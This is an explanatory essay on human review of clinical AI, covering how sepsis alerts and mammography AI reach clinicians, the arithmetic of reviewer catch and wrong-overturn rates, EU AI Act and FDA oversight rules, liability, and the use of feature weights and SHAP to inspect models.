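# Human review of clinical AI: what feature weights, uncertainty signals and flags are for, and whether they work

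## How a prediction reaches a clinician, and what a review can add

Clinical prediction systems use a patient's records or images to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or to develop one soon. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis, help read mammograms and pick out urgent scans. Most newer systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to many past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a reviewer, a clinician who checks the output before it takes effect or decides in the system's place. Lawmakers also rely on human review. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

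Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology and law, that overseers can miss wrong outputs and can also introduce errors and biases of their own. A badly designed review may add little beyond the appearance of control, because it makes someone responsible for harm they had no real means of preventing. How much a review adds depends first on what reaches the reviewer.

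### From patient data to a nurse's screen

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how its predictions reach clinicians. Every hour, software pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines from the electronic record. The model uses these to calculate a risk score for sepsis beginning within the next four hours.

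Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system recommends action or raises an alert. A lower threshold increases sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies) but reduces specificity (the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears). The San Diego team set its threshold to reach a sensitivity of 80%. Earlier work had found that only about one in five alerts at that setting was correct.

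When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, an alert shows the inputs that raised the score most. The nurse can answer that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment or a workup is already under way, or that a physician will be notified immediately. More than half of the answers were the last of these, and nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without answering. The physician then decides about antibiotics. The alert load was light, at 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse.

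In the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues projected from the earlier trend. The study was not randomized and had no comparison group from the same months, so the difference may have other causes. It also evaluated the model, the alert and the nurse together, so it cannot separate the effect of the nurse's judgment from that of the model.

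The Epic Sepsis Model version 2, part of a widely used electronic record system, produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital picks its own threshold. A higher score means more risk, but the scores are not calibrated as probabilities, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the model silently over 31,951 hospitalizations around Boston with the vendor's suggested starting threshold of 25. They found six false alerts for every true one when they judged each hospitalization by its highest relevant score, and about 24 when they judged each prediction separately. They argue that the second figure is closer to what a clinician faces.

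The researchers also simulated muting the system for eight hours after each alert, a common way to reduce excessive alerts. The model's already modest ability to distinguish sick patients from well ones fell almost to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones. The San Diego system has a similar rule: an answer of "no infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours, so a nurse who gives that answer wrongly at noon may get no further alert until 8 p.m.

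Another limit of alert-based review is that the nurse reviews only patients whose scores are above the threshold. If the model gives a septic patient a low score, no alert appears, and clinicians have to identify that patient through ordinary care without the model's help.

### Where the review sits

The San Diego nurse gets the AI's advice while still deciding, which is convenient but exposes the nurse to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Most alternatives to this arrangement come from breast screening, where many programmes already have two people read every mammogram. If the readers think something looks wrong, the programme calls the woman back for further tests (recall). If they disagree, a further reading settles the matter (arbitration).

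In such a programme, AI can replace the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, with 22 human readers arbitrating in pairs. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, after allowing for mammograms the AI could not handle, while arbitrations rose by 53%, so much of the human work moved to arbitration, where people could overrule the AI. Arbitration removed many false recalls, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. But the arbitrators also overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Of these women, 13 had cancers that the original screening found, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next screening round. Interval cancers are found through symptoms after a clear screen and before the next one.

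German screening sites have used an alert that appears only after the clinician has decided. In the system described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), the radiologist first reads the mammogram with no alert showing. If the radiologist judges it unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. The same software also tags low-risk examinations as "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists see this tag before they read the mammogram and the alert only afterwards, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

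People can also review only flagged cases, where a flag is any mark that sends a case to a person for a first or further look. It then matters who, if anyone, has read the rest. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a system in which the AI alone read the mammograms it confidently classed as normal and referred the suspicious and uncertain ones to a radiologist. In Aberdeen, by contrast, two people had already read every mammogram before the AI could send any back for an extra look. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of fitting the same software into the Aberdeen service, most of them by simulation. The reading workload ranged from 6% above routine to 44% below it, which suggests that the phrase "AI with human review" tells a reader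 little about how a service works.

Finally, clinicians can audit a sample of cases afterwards. When the San Diego group updated COMPOSER, two clinicians reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that both found grounds to suspect a bacterial infection at the time of the alarm in 31 of the 50, so many of the "false" alarms were worth a doctor's visit. Gaube and colleagues would call this systemic rather than real-time oversight. It comes too late to help the patients in the sample, though it can change the system for later ones. A sample made up only of alarms also leaves out the patients the model missed.

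### What the reviewer gets to work with

Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring part of oversight as a signal detection task, like listening for a faint tone in noise. Cues that something is wrong must be available, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Designers offer three kinds of help with this.

Inspectability is meant to let the reviewer see why an output may be wrong, as with the list of top reasons on the San Diego alert. If the alert rests mainly on a fast heart rate, and the nurse knows that the patient has just inhaled a drug that speeds up the heart, the nurse has a specific reason to doubt the alert. A feature weight is a number for how far one input moved a prediction up or down. Some models have weights that can be read directly. For the others, developers estimate the weights with an attribution method, such as SHAP or a heat map laid over an image.

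In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) objects that explanations computed after the prediction are only approximations, that small changes in the input can alter them, and that different methods can contradict each other on the same case. They may raise trust without making anyone better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. An AI can also be right to recall a woman but fail to mark her cancer correctly. In the London arbitrations, Warren and colleagues knew the true position of the cancer for 84 of the women whom the AI had rightly recalled and the arbitrators had cleared. The AI had not marked the cancer correctly in 36 of them. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue inside the AI's box had a sound reason to reject the mark, even though the woman had cancer. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still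 cleared the women.

An uncertainty signal is any output that indicates how likely a prediction is to be wrong, so it should help the reviewer know when to be wary. Uncertainty is different from risk. A patient with half of the laboratory results missing may get a low risk score because the model has little data, and Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, worry that such a score creates a false sense of safety. Their system, COMPOSER, uses conformal prediction, a family of methods whose standard form returns a set of possible answers containing the true one at a chosen average rate. COMPOSER compares each new patient with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the new case resembles neither closely enough, the system marks it "indeterminate" and withholds a prediction. That happened in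 roughly 20% of the hourly checks on patients without sepsis and 8% of those on patients with it. On data from an outside hospital, COMPOSER produced about 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. The team conceded that it was "not readily obvious" how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score.

Flags are meant to direct reviewers' attention. A designer can base them on risk, uncertainty or a fixed rule. The updated COMPOSER treats scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a range that includes the old threshold of 0.6, as too uncertain to act on directly. Scores above that range trigger an alarm immediately. For scores within it, a language model first checks the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that mimic it. On past cases, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed, from 72.9%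 to 72.1%. A hospital could instead have a person review the cases in this range.

### The arithmetic of review

Call the AI's error rate e, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewer corrects some share c of the wrong outputs; this is the catch rate. The reviewer also changes some share w of the correct outputs to wrong ones; this is the wrong-overturn rate. After the review, the errors left are the AI's mistakes that got through, e(1 − c), and the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)w:

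final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review therefore helps only if c·e is greater than w(1 − e), meaning that the reviewer corrects more wrong outputs than they introduce.

Review can raise the error rate even when the reviewer leaves most correct outputs alone. Suppose an AI with a 5% error rate produces 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a wrong-overturn rate of 3%. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 wrong outputs but spoils an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct ones, which raises the error rate to 5.85%. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one, so even a low wrong-overturn rate can add more errors than the reviewer removes. To break even at this catch rate, the reviewer would need a wrong-overturn rate of about 2.1%.

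The better the AI, the tighter that limit becomes:

| AI error rate | Correct outputs for each wrong one | Highest w at which a 40% catch rate breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

If a hospital installs a better model and its reviewers keep working in the same way, their review could become harmful even if it was useful before.

The formula also shows what a flag has to achieve. Keep the same AI and the same reviewer, but send the reviewer only 100 of the 1,000 cases, and suppose that the flags are good enough to put 25 of the 50 errors among them. The reviewer now corrects 10 errors and spoils 2.25 of the 75 correct outputs. The overall error rate falls to about 4.2%, from a tenth of the work. If the flags are no better than chance, the 100 cases contain only 5 errors; the reviewer corrects 2, spoils 2.85, and the review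 does harm again. Cutting the reviewer's workload isn't enough. The flags must gather the errors in one place. (All this assumes that c and w stay the same when the reviewer knows a case carries a flag, which they may not.)

Neither rate appears in a hospital's ordinary records, because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. An evaluator can wait for the patients' outcomes, or place known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real ones and count how many the reviewer corrects. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used known outcomes. Four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the marks of a first reader, which was sometimes a commercial AI and sometimes another radiologist. Across both kinds of first reader, there were 1,760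 double readings, and the first reader was wrong in 446 of them, so e is about 25%. The second readers corrected 213 of those errors, a catch rate of 48%, and wrongly changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings, a wrong-overturn rate of 5%. Review lowered the error rate to 17%, because the first readers made enough errors for the corrections to outnumber the 68 new mistakes.

The formula treats every error as equally bad, and these counts show why that is a weakness. Most of the gain came from false alarms, which fell from 394 to 256. Missed cancers fell from 52 to 45, because the second readers found 20 that the AI had missed but dismissed 13 that it had correctly marked. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall would need to apply the formula to each separately. The rates also can't be assumed to hold in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred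 has cancer and readers may be less watchful.

### Two pass marks

So far the comparison has been with the AI working alone, but that isn't the only sensible one. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), which tested physicians on heart sounds with an increasingly unreliable AI, suggests that oversight may count as successful if the clinician and the AI together beat the AI alone (here called the AI mark), or if together they do no worse than the unaided clinician (the clinician mark). The reviewer in the invented example fails the AI mark, with an error rate of 5.85% against the AI's 5%. If clinicians without the AI would have been wrong 8% of the time, the same reviewer passes the clinician mark.

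Sánchez recounts a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues that had a similar result. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with GPT-4 therefore did far worse than GPT-4 alone. They seem to have done at least as well as physicians without it, although the trial was too small to rule out a loss of up to four points.

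The mammogram study by Sossavi and colleagues found the opposite. The AI alone was right 74.0% of the time, and the AI followed by a radiologist was right 80.8% of the time. But the radiologists who served as first readers averaged 84.5% on their own. The comparison with them is a little rough, since different radiologists did the first and second readings. Still, a hospital that compared the reviewed results only with the AI's would have concluded that its reviewers were doing well, even though a single radiologist without AI would have been more accurate on average.

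The right mark depends on the alternative. If clinicians would otherwise work as they did before, the clinician mark shows whether patients gain or lose. If a hospital is considering letting the system act without a reviewer, the AI mark is the relevant one. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding standard, synergy, in which the pair outperforms both the human and the AI. Neither the GPT-4 trial nor the mammogram study met it.

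## What the law requires of the reviewer and of the software

European law will require makers of most medical AI to make human review possible. American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if its maker intends clinicians to review its advice. Neither sets a minimum share of AI errors that reviewing clinicians must catch, or requires a clinician and an AI together to perform better than either alone.

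To see how far these rules reach, suppose a company sells hospitals a sepsis tool. Every hour, it uses the vital signs and laboratory results that staff have entered in each patient's record to estimate the chance of sepsis within the next four hours. If the estimate is above a threshold, the tool sends the nurse an alert with the estimated risk, the five largest feature weights and a single recommendation, to start antibiotics.

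### Five things a reviewer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical AI counts as high-risk if EU device law covers it and requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that certifies devices. Most AI medical software, including clinical decision support, needs this assessment, so the sepsis tool would almost certainly be high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the "provider", here the company that makes the tool, and the "deployer", here the hospital.

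Article 14 is mainly about the maker, who must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as amended in July 2026. The maker can build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things.

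Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected results. For the sepsis tool, that includes knowing how many septic patients it misses and what it does when half the laboratory results are absent. Monitoring is harder to arrange than understanding. If the laboratory changes the units for a blood test and the tool starts to underestimate risk, a nurse with six patients sees only fewer alerts and can't tell this from a quiet night. Somebody has to watch the alert counts for the whole hospital, and that person needs different information than the nurse does.

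Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because a nurse can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong alert. Experiments are needed to find out whether awareness changes what reviewers do.

The next ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, whatever interpretation tools are available. The wording does not require a maker to supply feature weights, but it does suggest that a nurse should know whether the tool's scores are calibrated as probabilities, which the Epic model's are not. If the maker shows feature weights, the nurse also needs to know that they describe the model's calculation, not the causes of the patient's illness.

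Article 14 also requires that the reviewer be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all. The sepsis tool could provide this with a button marked "no suspicion of infection". The button would be of little use if the hospital's protocol required antibiotics after every alert unless the nurse telephoned a senior doctor. Article 14 treats overriding purely as a protection, and the only part of it that could cover reviewers overriding correct outputs is its general aim of minimizing risks to health.

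Finally, overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. If someone switches off a sepsis alert system and nobody on the ward notices, nurses may take the absence of alerts as reassurance. A safe stop would need a visible notice and a return to whatever sepsis checks the ward used before.

Article 14 requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not require a clinician to look at every output. Its rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is stricter. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

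### What the hospital receives and what it must do

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could change it, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting outputs. The company might have to disclose, for example, that its sepsis tool is less accurate when the latest blood results are more than 12 hours old.

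Some of the most useful items are required only conditionally. The maker must report performance in particular groups of patients only "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A hospital that treats many cancer patients should ask for the group figures anyway, because these patients' white cell counts are often abnormal before any infection. The accuracy given in the instructions is that of the software alone, and Article 13 does not require the maker to report how accurate nurses are when they use the software.

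Article 26 sets out the hospital's own duties (European Commission, *Article 26*). The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters for the sepsis tool because a nurse who is only allowed to pass alerts on to a doctor cannot really override them. Support could reasonably include enough time to look at the patient's chart, but the article doesn't specify time or workload, and it leaves hospitals free to organize their own staff.

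| Matter | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Writes instructions with tested accuracy and known limits | Follows the instructions |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained people with authority and support |
| Input data | Specifies the data, when appropriate | Ensures that data under its control are relevant and representative |
| Faults | Receives the hospital's reports | Monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents, and suspends use if the system may be unsafe |
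| Records | Explains how to collect and read the logs, where relevant | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

The article requires the hospital to keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. These logs may show that an alert fired without showing what the nurse decided or why, so they may not be enough to calculate a catch rate, which requires the alert, the nurse's decision and the patient's eventual diagnosis. Six months is probably long enough to learn whether a patient had sepsis, but it is far too short for breast screening, where an interval cancer may appear a year or two after a clear mammogram. A screening programme therefore has good grounds for keeping its logs much longer.

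Employers must tell affected staff and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. The duty to tell people that a system helps make decisions about them is narrower, covering only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Most medical devices are instead high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I. But Annex III includes emergency triage systems, so a sepsis tool that ranked patients on arrival at an emergency department might fall under both annexes.

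### When the European duties start, and whether they will

Hospitals and makers do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

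Parliament announced its approval of the amendments on 16 June in a press release, *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and the amendments took effect on 27 July. The new law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the August 2028 date for AI in regulated products. The duties for Annex III uses start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

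According to a European Parliament summary, the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. The industry association MedTech Europe made the same case in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, where it called the delay a "pragmatic necessity" but wrote that the substance must not wait. The argument has some merit, because without a standard, both the maker of a sepsis tool and the notified body that assesses it have to guess what "effectively" overseeing the tool involves. But the delay also means that hospitals can use these systems for another year without the Act's oversight duties.

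Health Action International, a non-profit group that works on access to medicines, opposes removing medical devices from the high-risk duties altogether, a more drastic change than the one-year delay. Its paper *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that people will not take up medical AI systems unless they trust them to be safe and reliable. Someone could accept that argument and still accept the delay.

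The European Commission proposed such an exemption in December 2025, in a separate revision of the device laws. AI devices would formally stay within the AI Act, but its high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them unless the Commission later reinstated some. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte argue that clinicians would still have to interpret outputs safely, but would go back to relying on device instructions that typically cover purpose and performance and contain little about uncertainty, automation bias or a model's decline over time.

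Manufacturers reply that two overlapping sets of rules add cost without adding safety. When the May agreement kept devices under both, MedTech Europe wrote in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that this was not the outcome it had sought. But the agreement gave the Commission power to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. That would address real duplication while keeping the duties that device law lacks, which seem to include oversight.

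Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies with a commercial interest in independent testing, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the Council also has a say. A hospital planning its review now can use Article 14 as a checklist but shouldn't assume that the law will require its suppliers to help.

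### The American exclusion for reviewable advice

In the United States, the possibility of review helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
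2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It published a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current version, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. The FDA's commissioner presented the first revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". But the law firm Covington concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency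 had kept many of its existing policies and made no fundamental shift toward deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, pointed out that the FDA had not asked for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size, and that the text did not mention artificial intelligence specifically.

To meet the fourth criterion, software must give the clinician enough information about the basis of its advice. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said the maker should describe the product's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. The maker should also explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data the developers relied on, and how well the product did in clinical validation. The output for each patient should point out relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected values. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) similarly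 concluded from the 6 January revision that the more the software is a "black box" to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will treat it as a device.

The sepsis tool's list of five feature weights would cover only a small part of this. It shows what raised one patient's score, but a nurse could read it without learning that the developers tested the model only on adults, or that the patient's latest blood results were missing.

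The 2026 guidance loosens the FDA's policy on software that gives one recommendation instead of several. A specific output or directive still fails the third criterion, because it goes beyond supporting a clinician's judgment. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One FDA example is software that recommends a particular approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA could change this enforcement policy without any change in the statute.

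The concession is in tension with the FDA's 2022 warning that a single answer may encourage automation bias more than a list of options does, since a list gives the clinician something to compare. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley's analysis of the January revision, focuses on the same problem. The FDA's new position is still defensible, because adding two poor options to one sensible recommendation does not make review any easier.

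Urgency counts against a product because a clinician with no time to check the advice will tend to rely on it. Under the current guidance, the FDA would not enforce the rules against software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device that the agency oversees. High automation also counts against a product, because the third criterion covers software that informs a clinician's decision, and the clinician has less to judge as the software comes closer to making the decision itself.

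### The sepsis tool under both regimes

In the United States, the tool would meet the first criterion if it used only finished laboratory results and vital signs that staff record at intervals, because the FDA does not generally treat such measurements as a "pattern". A continuous feed from a bedside monitor would probably be enough to make the tool a device. The tool could also fail the second criterion, which requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of each input. Unexpected inputs, such as the hour at which a doctor ordered a test, sometimes improve a machine learning model's predictions, and a maker might struggle to justify using them.

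The advice to start antibiotics might qualify for the new leniency on single recommendations, but the four-hour prediction almost certainly would not, given the FDA's 24-hour example. The 2022 guidance explicitly listed software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. The company would therefore have to comply with the FDA's device rules. It might avoid them entirely if it instead sold software that estimated a patient's risk of infection over the coming year and suggested a vaccination.

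In Europe, both products would probably count as high-risk devices, and from August 2028, under the current text, the company would have to design both for human oversight. The European duties depend much less on how urgent the decision is.

Neither regime requires evidence that nurses catch the tool's mistakes. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that nurses must catch, no limit on how often they wrongly overturn the tool, and no requirement to test them with planted errors. Two hospitals could both claim to comply if they assigned trained staff, followed the instructions and kept their logs, even if nurses corrected 60% of the tool's errors at one and 10% at the other. The best counterargument rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14. A notified body could reasonably decide that a maker has not shown effective oversight until the maker has tested whether nurses notice wrong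 alerts, and a future standard could make such a test routine.

The fourth criterion of the American exclusion concerns what the maker intends, so a product can qualify because clinicians could check its reasoning, whether or not they do. For excluded software, the clinician's check largely replaces the regulator's, but the exclusion does not require anyone to have measured how well that check works. A product that fails the criteria goes to the FDA, which may ask for evidence of performance. Makers of some image-reading software have submitted studies of clinicians working with and without it. These studies can show whether clinicians do better with the software, but not necessarily how often they correct its errors.

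### Who answers for a wrong decision

The Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of the boards that license and discipline American physicians, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. It says that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. They should be able to give a reason for following the advice and should document their reasons for departing from it. Physicians who follow the AI without a reason of their own may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The policy advises the boards, which act under their own states' laws, and states can experiment, as Utah has with its waiver for AI prescription renewals.

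This is stricter than anything in the AI Act or the FDA guidance, because it concerns what the physician actually did in a particular case. It gives physicians a good reason to think before they accept an alert, but it doesn't give them the information they need to do so. A physician who never learned that half of the laboratory results were missing may still have to defend the decision. The policy also applies to physicians, while the first person to judge the sepsis tool's alert would be a nurse, who answers to a different board.

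In Europe, national malpractice law and product liability law, not the AI Act, determine who compensates an injured patient. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective sepsis tool may have a claim against its maker as well as the hospital.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the tool gives a septic patient a low score and sends no alert. The boards' rules about giving reasons barely apply, because the nurse has no alert to accept or override. The clinicians still owe the patient ordinary care, and a lawyer may later ask whether they would have looked more closely without the tool.

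## Giving the reviewer feature weights

A company that wants clinicians to check its software will usually start by showing them feature weights, which are easy to produce and which clinicians tend to like. The evidence on whether weights help anyone catch a wrong prediction is mostly discouraging. They have been more useful for finding faults in a model before a hospital starts using it.

### Weights that belong to the model

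Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, gives every input a fixed weight. To score a patient, it adds the patient's weights to a baseline and converts the total to a probability. The total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

In an invented example, a score estimates the risk that a pneumonia patient will die. The patient is 80, has asthma, and has a high blood lactate level, which is often a sign that the tissues are short of oxygen.

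| Part of the score | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 |
| Age | +0.8 |
| Lactate | +1.2 |
| Asthma | −0.6 |
| Total | −1.6 |

A total of −1.6 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.6), or about 17%. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.0 and the probability about 27%. The weights add up in log-odds but not in percentages. For a patient with no risk factors beyond the baseline, the same asthma term would lower the risk from 4.7% to 2.7%, a drop of two points instead of ten. A nurse who sees only "asthma −0.6" can't easily work out how much the term lowers a particular patient's risk.

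Fixed weights are often too crude, because risk rarely rises in a straight line. A generalized additive model gives each input a curve instead:

log-odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(lactate) + f₃(asthma) + …

The age curve might stay flat up to 50 and then climb steeply. Developers can also add terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and draw them as colored grids. Anyone can still see exactly how much each term added to a patient's score, because the score is the sum of the terms.

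### The asthma fault

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described such a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They trained it on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of its terms lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma.

That was true of the records, though any doctor would find it odd. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The survey *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) points out that a hospital using the model to decide whom to admit would have given these patients a lower priority. They would then have missed the care that had kept them alive. The asthma term in the invented score has the same fault. If the hospital admitted only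 patients with a risk above 20%, it would send the 80-year-old home solely because of that term.

Researchers had seen this pattern before. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting pneumonia deaths, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) But another method in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers risk, and the team assumed that the neural networks had learned this too. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about faults they couldn't see. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The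 team chose logistic regression, whose asthma weight they could change directly.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues built a readable model without giving up accuracy. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The model also revealed two suspicious terms that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to protect patients, perhaps because these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete a term like this or redraw its curve without changing the rest of the model.

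Ordinary accuracy testing would probably not have found the asthma fault. Developers usually test a model on patients held back from training, and those with asthma had also gone to intensive care. On their records, the faulty model may well be more accurate than a corrected one. This is the best argument I know of for feature weights in medicine, but it is an argument for using them to inspect a model before use.

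Judging one patient's prediction at the bedside is a different job from inspecting a model. An inspector has hours or days to look at every term across thousands of patients and ask whether any of them makes no medical sense. A nurse has a minute or two to decide whether this prediction is wrong for this patient. The asthma fault would also be hard to see from the bedside. The San Diego sepsis alert shows the inputs that raised the score most, so a display like it would leave out the asthma term, which lowers the score. The term does the most harm when it moves a patient below the alert threshold, because then no alert appears.

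Even an inspector has to interpret a weight in light of the other inputs. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if developers added an input closely correlated with asthma and retrained the pneumonia model, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. Both the old and new weights would be correctly calculated, because each describes what asthma adds to the prediction beyond the model's other inputs.

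### Weights estimated afterwards

Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no short list of weights to read, so developers estimate them. For tables of patient data, the usual method is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. It splits a single prediction into a sum:

model output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the average output for a reference group of patients, and each other term is the share SHAP assigns to one input. The method comes from game theory. *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, which describes a sepsis predictor built into a hospital's record system, compares the inputs to players who divide a payoff fairly.

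Suppose the model's average output is −3.0 in log-odds. Its output would be −2.0 with only the patient's lactate, −2.6 with only the heart rate, and −1.0 with both. Lactate adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes after the heart rate, so SHAP gives it the average, +1.3. The heart rate gets +0.7, calculated the same way. Adding both values to −3.0 gives −1.0, the model's actual output.

A real model may have dozens of inputs and far too many possible orders to try, so the software tries a sample of the orders or takes shortcuts. It also needs a rule for what the model would predict without a given input. Usually it replaces the missing input with values from other patients, and different ways of filling it in can produce different weights.

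The shares add up to the prediction whether or not the prediction is right, so a nurse can't detect an error by checking that the list accounts for the score.

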